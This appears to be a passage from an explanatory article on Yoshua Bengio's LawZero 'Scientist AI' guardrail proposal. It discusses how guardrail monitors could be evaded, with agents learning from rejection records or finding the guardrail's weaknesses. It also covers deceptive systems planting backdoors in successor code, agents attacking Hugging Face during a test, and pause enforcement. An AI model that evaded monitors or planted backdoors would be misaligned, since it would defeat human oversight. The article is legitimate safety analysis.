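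Companies have some commercial reasons to adopt a guardrail. Patriquin notes that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and a monitor that made those losses rarer could make insurance cheaper. Ramadori said his staff would celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. The bad outcome for LawZero is that nobody buys it while models are still dangerous, which could easily happen if the guardrail slowed agents down or if most of the harm fell on people other than the customer.

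The guardrail must also keep up with the agents. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial contest is "hopeless", because a capable enough agent could find the weaknesses in any imperfect guardrail. He proposes training the agent and guardrail together, which LawZero can do for its own agent but not for Claude or Gemini. The developers of those models would at least have to avoid training agents on records of what the guardrail rejected, since an agent could learn from those records how to get past it.

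A less capable guardrail might still be useful as a second opinion. Wiblin said that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor itself because it did the job better than other models, even though it is odd to rely on a model that itself needs monitoring. Bengio agreed that a system built very differently would be less likely to share the agent's reasons for hiding something.

The most dangerous agents may be ones that the public never uses. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking a cybersecurity test. A guardrail that checked only public products would miss such agents, so LawZero would need the companies to run its guardrail on internal agents, including those that write code for the next generation of models. Some employees would probably welcome this. In his October letter, Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, on colleagues who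 see a decent chance that the race spirals out of control but stay and try to make their own work safe.

### Research during a pause

The third strategy is to pause the development of dangerous agents and use a Scientist AI for research in the meantime. This fits the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues to use the system as a tool for building smarter AI safely. The strategy requires a Scientist AI that is good enough at research and governments that can enforce the pause.

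In 2023 Bengio was the lead signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but AI companies did not pause. In his October 2026 letter, he described briefing the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents and compared the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. That plan collapsed within a year. Bengio called for AI development to slow down, but doubted that governments would regulate it adequately in time.

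A Scientist AI can use the same chips, type of network and raw data as an ordinary model, which is a practical advantage but would make a pause harder to enforce. Inspectors at a large computing facility couldn't tell from the hardware alone whether it was training a permitted Predictor or a forbidden agent. They would have to examine the training code and the dataset, which companies and countries guard closely. A ban on all large training runs would be simpler to check, but it would also stop anyone from training a full-scale Scientist AI.

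Governments would also need to decide when to end the pause. LawZero's theorem can't tell them, because nobody can calculate the quantities in it.

Bengio also asks companies to stop using untrusted AI systems to design their successors, a narrower request that would not require a complete pause. He fears that a deceptive system could plant backdoors in code too complicated for people to check. A Scientist AI could review that code, or eventually help write it. Companies could adopt this restriction individually, but doing so would slow them relative to competitors that ignored it.

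### What success might encourage

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the proposal "fails to think through the consequences of success". For example, developers could use a good guardrail to justify building riskier agents. Suppose agents attempt ten seriously harmful actions a year and a guardrail stops nine of them. If the developer then trusts the guardrail enough to deploy agents that attempt 100, ten get through, and the public is no safer than it was without the guardrail.

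Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail "isn't the full answer", but would reduce the risks and give researchers more time to build a safe agent. He also believes that competition already pushes companies to take excessive risks. If so, they would release many of these agents even without LawZero's guardrail, so adding it would be an improvement. This argument is much weaker for a model that a company would otherwise hold back as too dangerous, because a guardrail that reassured executives could be the reason they release it.

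Other people could also turn the Predictor into an agent. Bengio replies that he intends to do this himself, with a safety goal built in, and that treaties and good governance must deal with anyone who removes that goal. But his plan for reaching full scale makes governance harder. If the proof of concept succeeds, large companies are supposed to adopt the method and train their own Predictors, and LawZero's board would have no authority over how they used them. LawZero could attach conditions to any software it licensed, but it has already published the main ideas.

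### How much time there is

80,000 Hours reports that critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. Bengio says he doesn't know how much time is left. In September 2026, Riehl reported that several researchers from large AI developers had recently warned that AI might kill everyone, potentially within the next decade.

The history of ordinary language models gives a rough idea of how long Scientist AI might take to mature. OpenAI's GPT-1, which Wiblin remembered as "complete rubbish" but an interesting proof of concept, appeared in 2018, eight years before today's agents. If Scientist AI took as long after a first demonstration in 2027, it would be ready in 2035. That would be too late to replace dangerous agents if they arrived by 2030, but early enough if they didn't arrive until 2040. Scientist AI could mature faster because it can reuse most of the existing technology, or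 more slowly because LawZero has much less money.

If dangerous agents are only a few years away, a guardrail based on an existing model is probably the only version that could be ready in time, and it would lack the formal guarantees. A pause would provide more time, but governments would have to agree on it and start enforcing it before those agents arrived.
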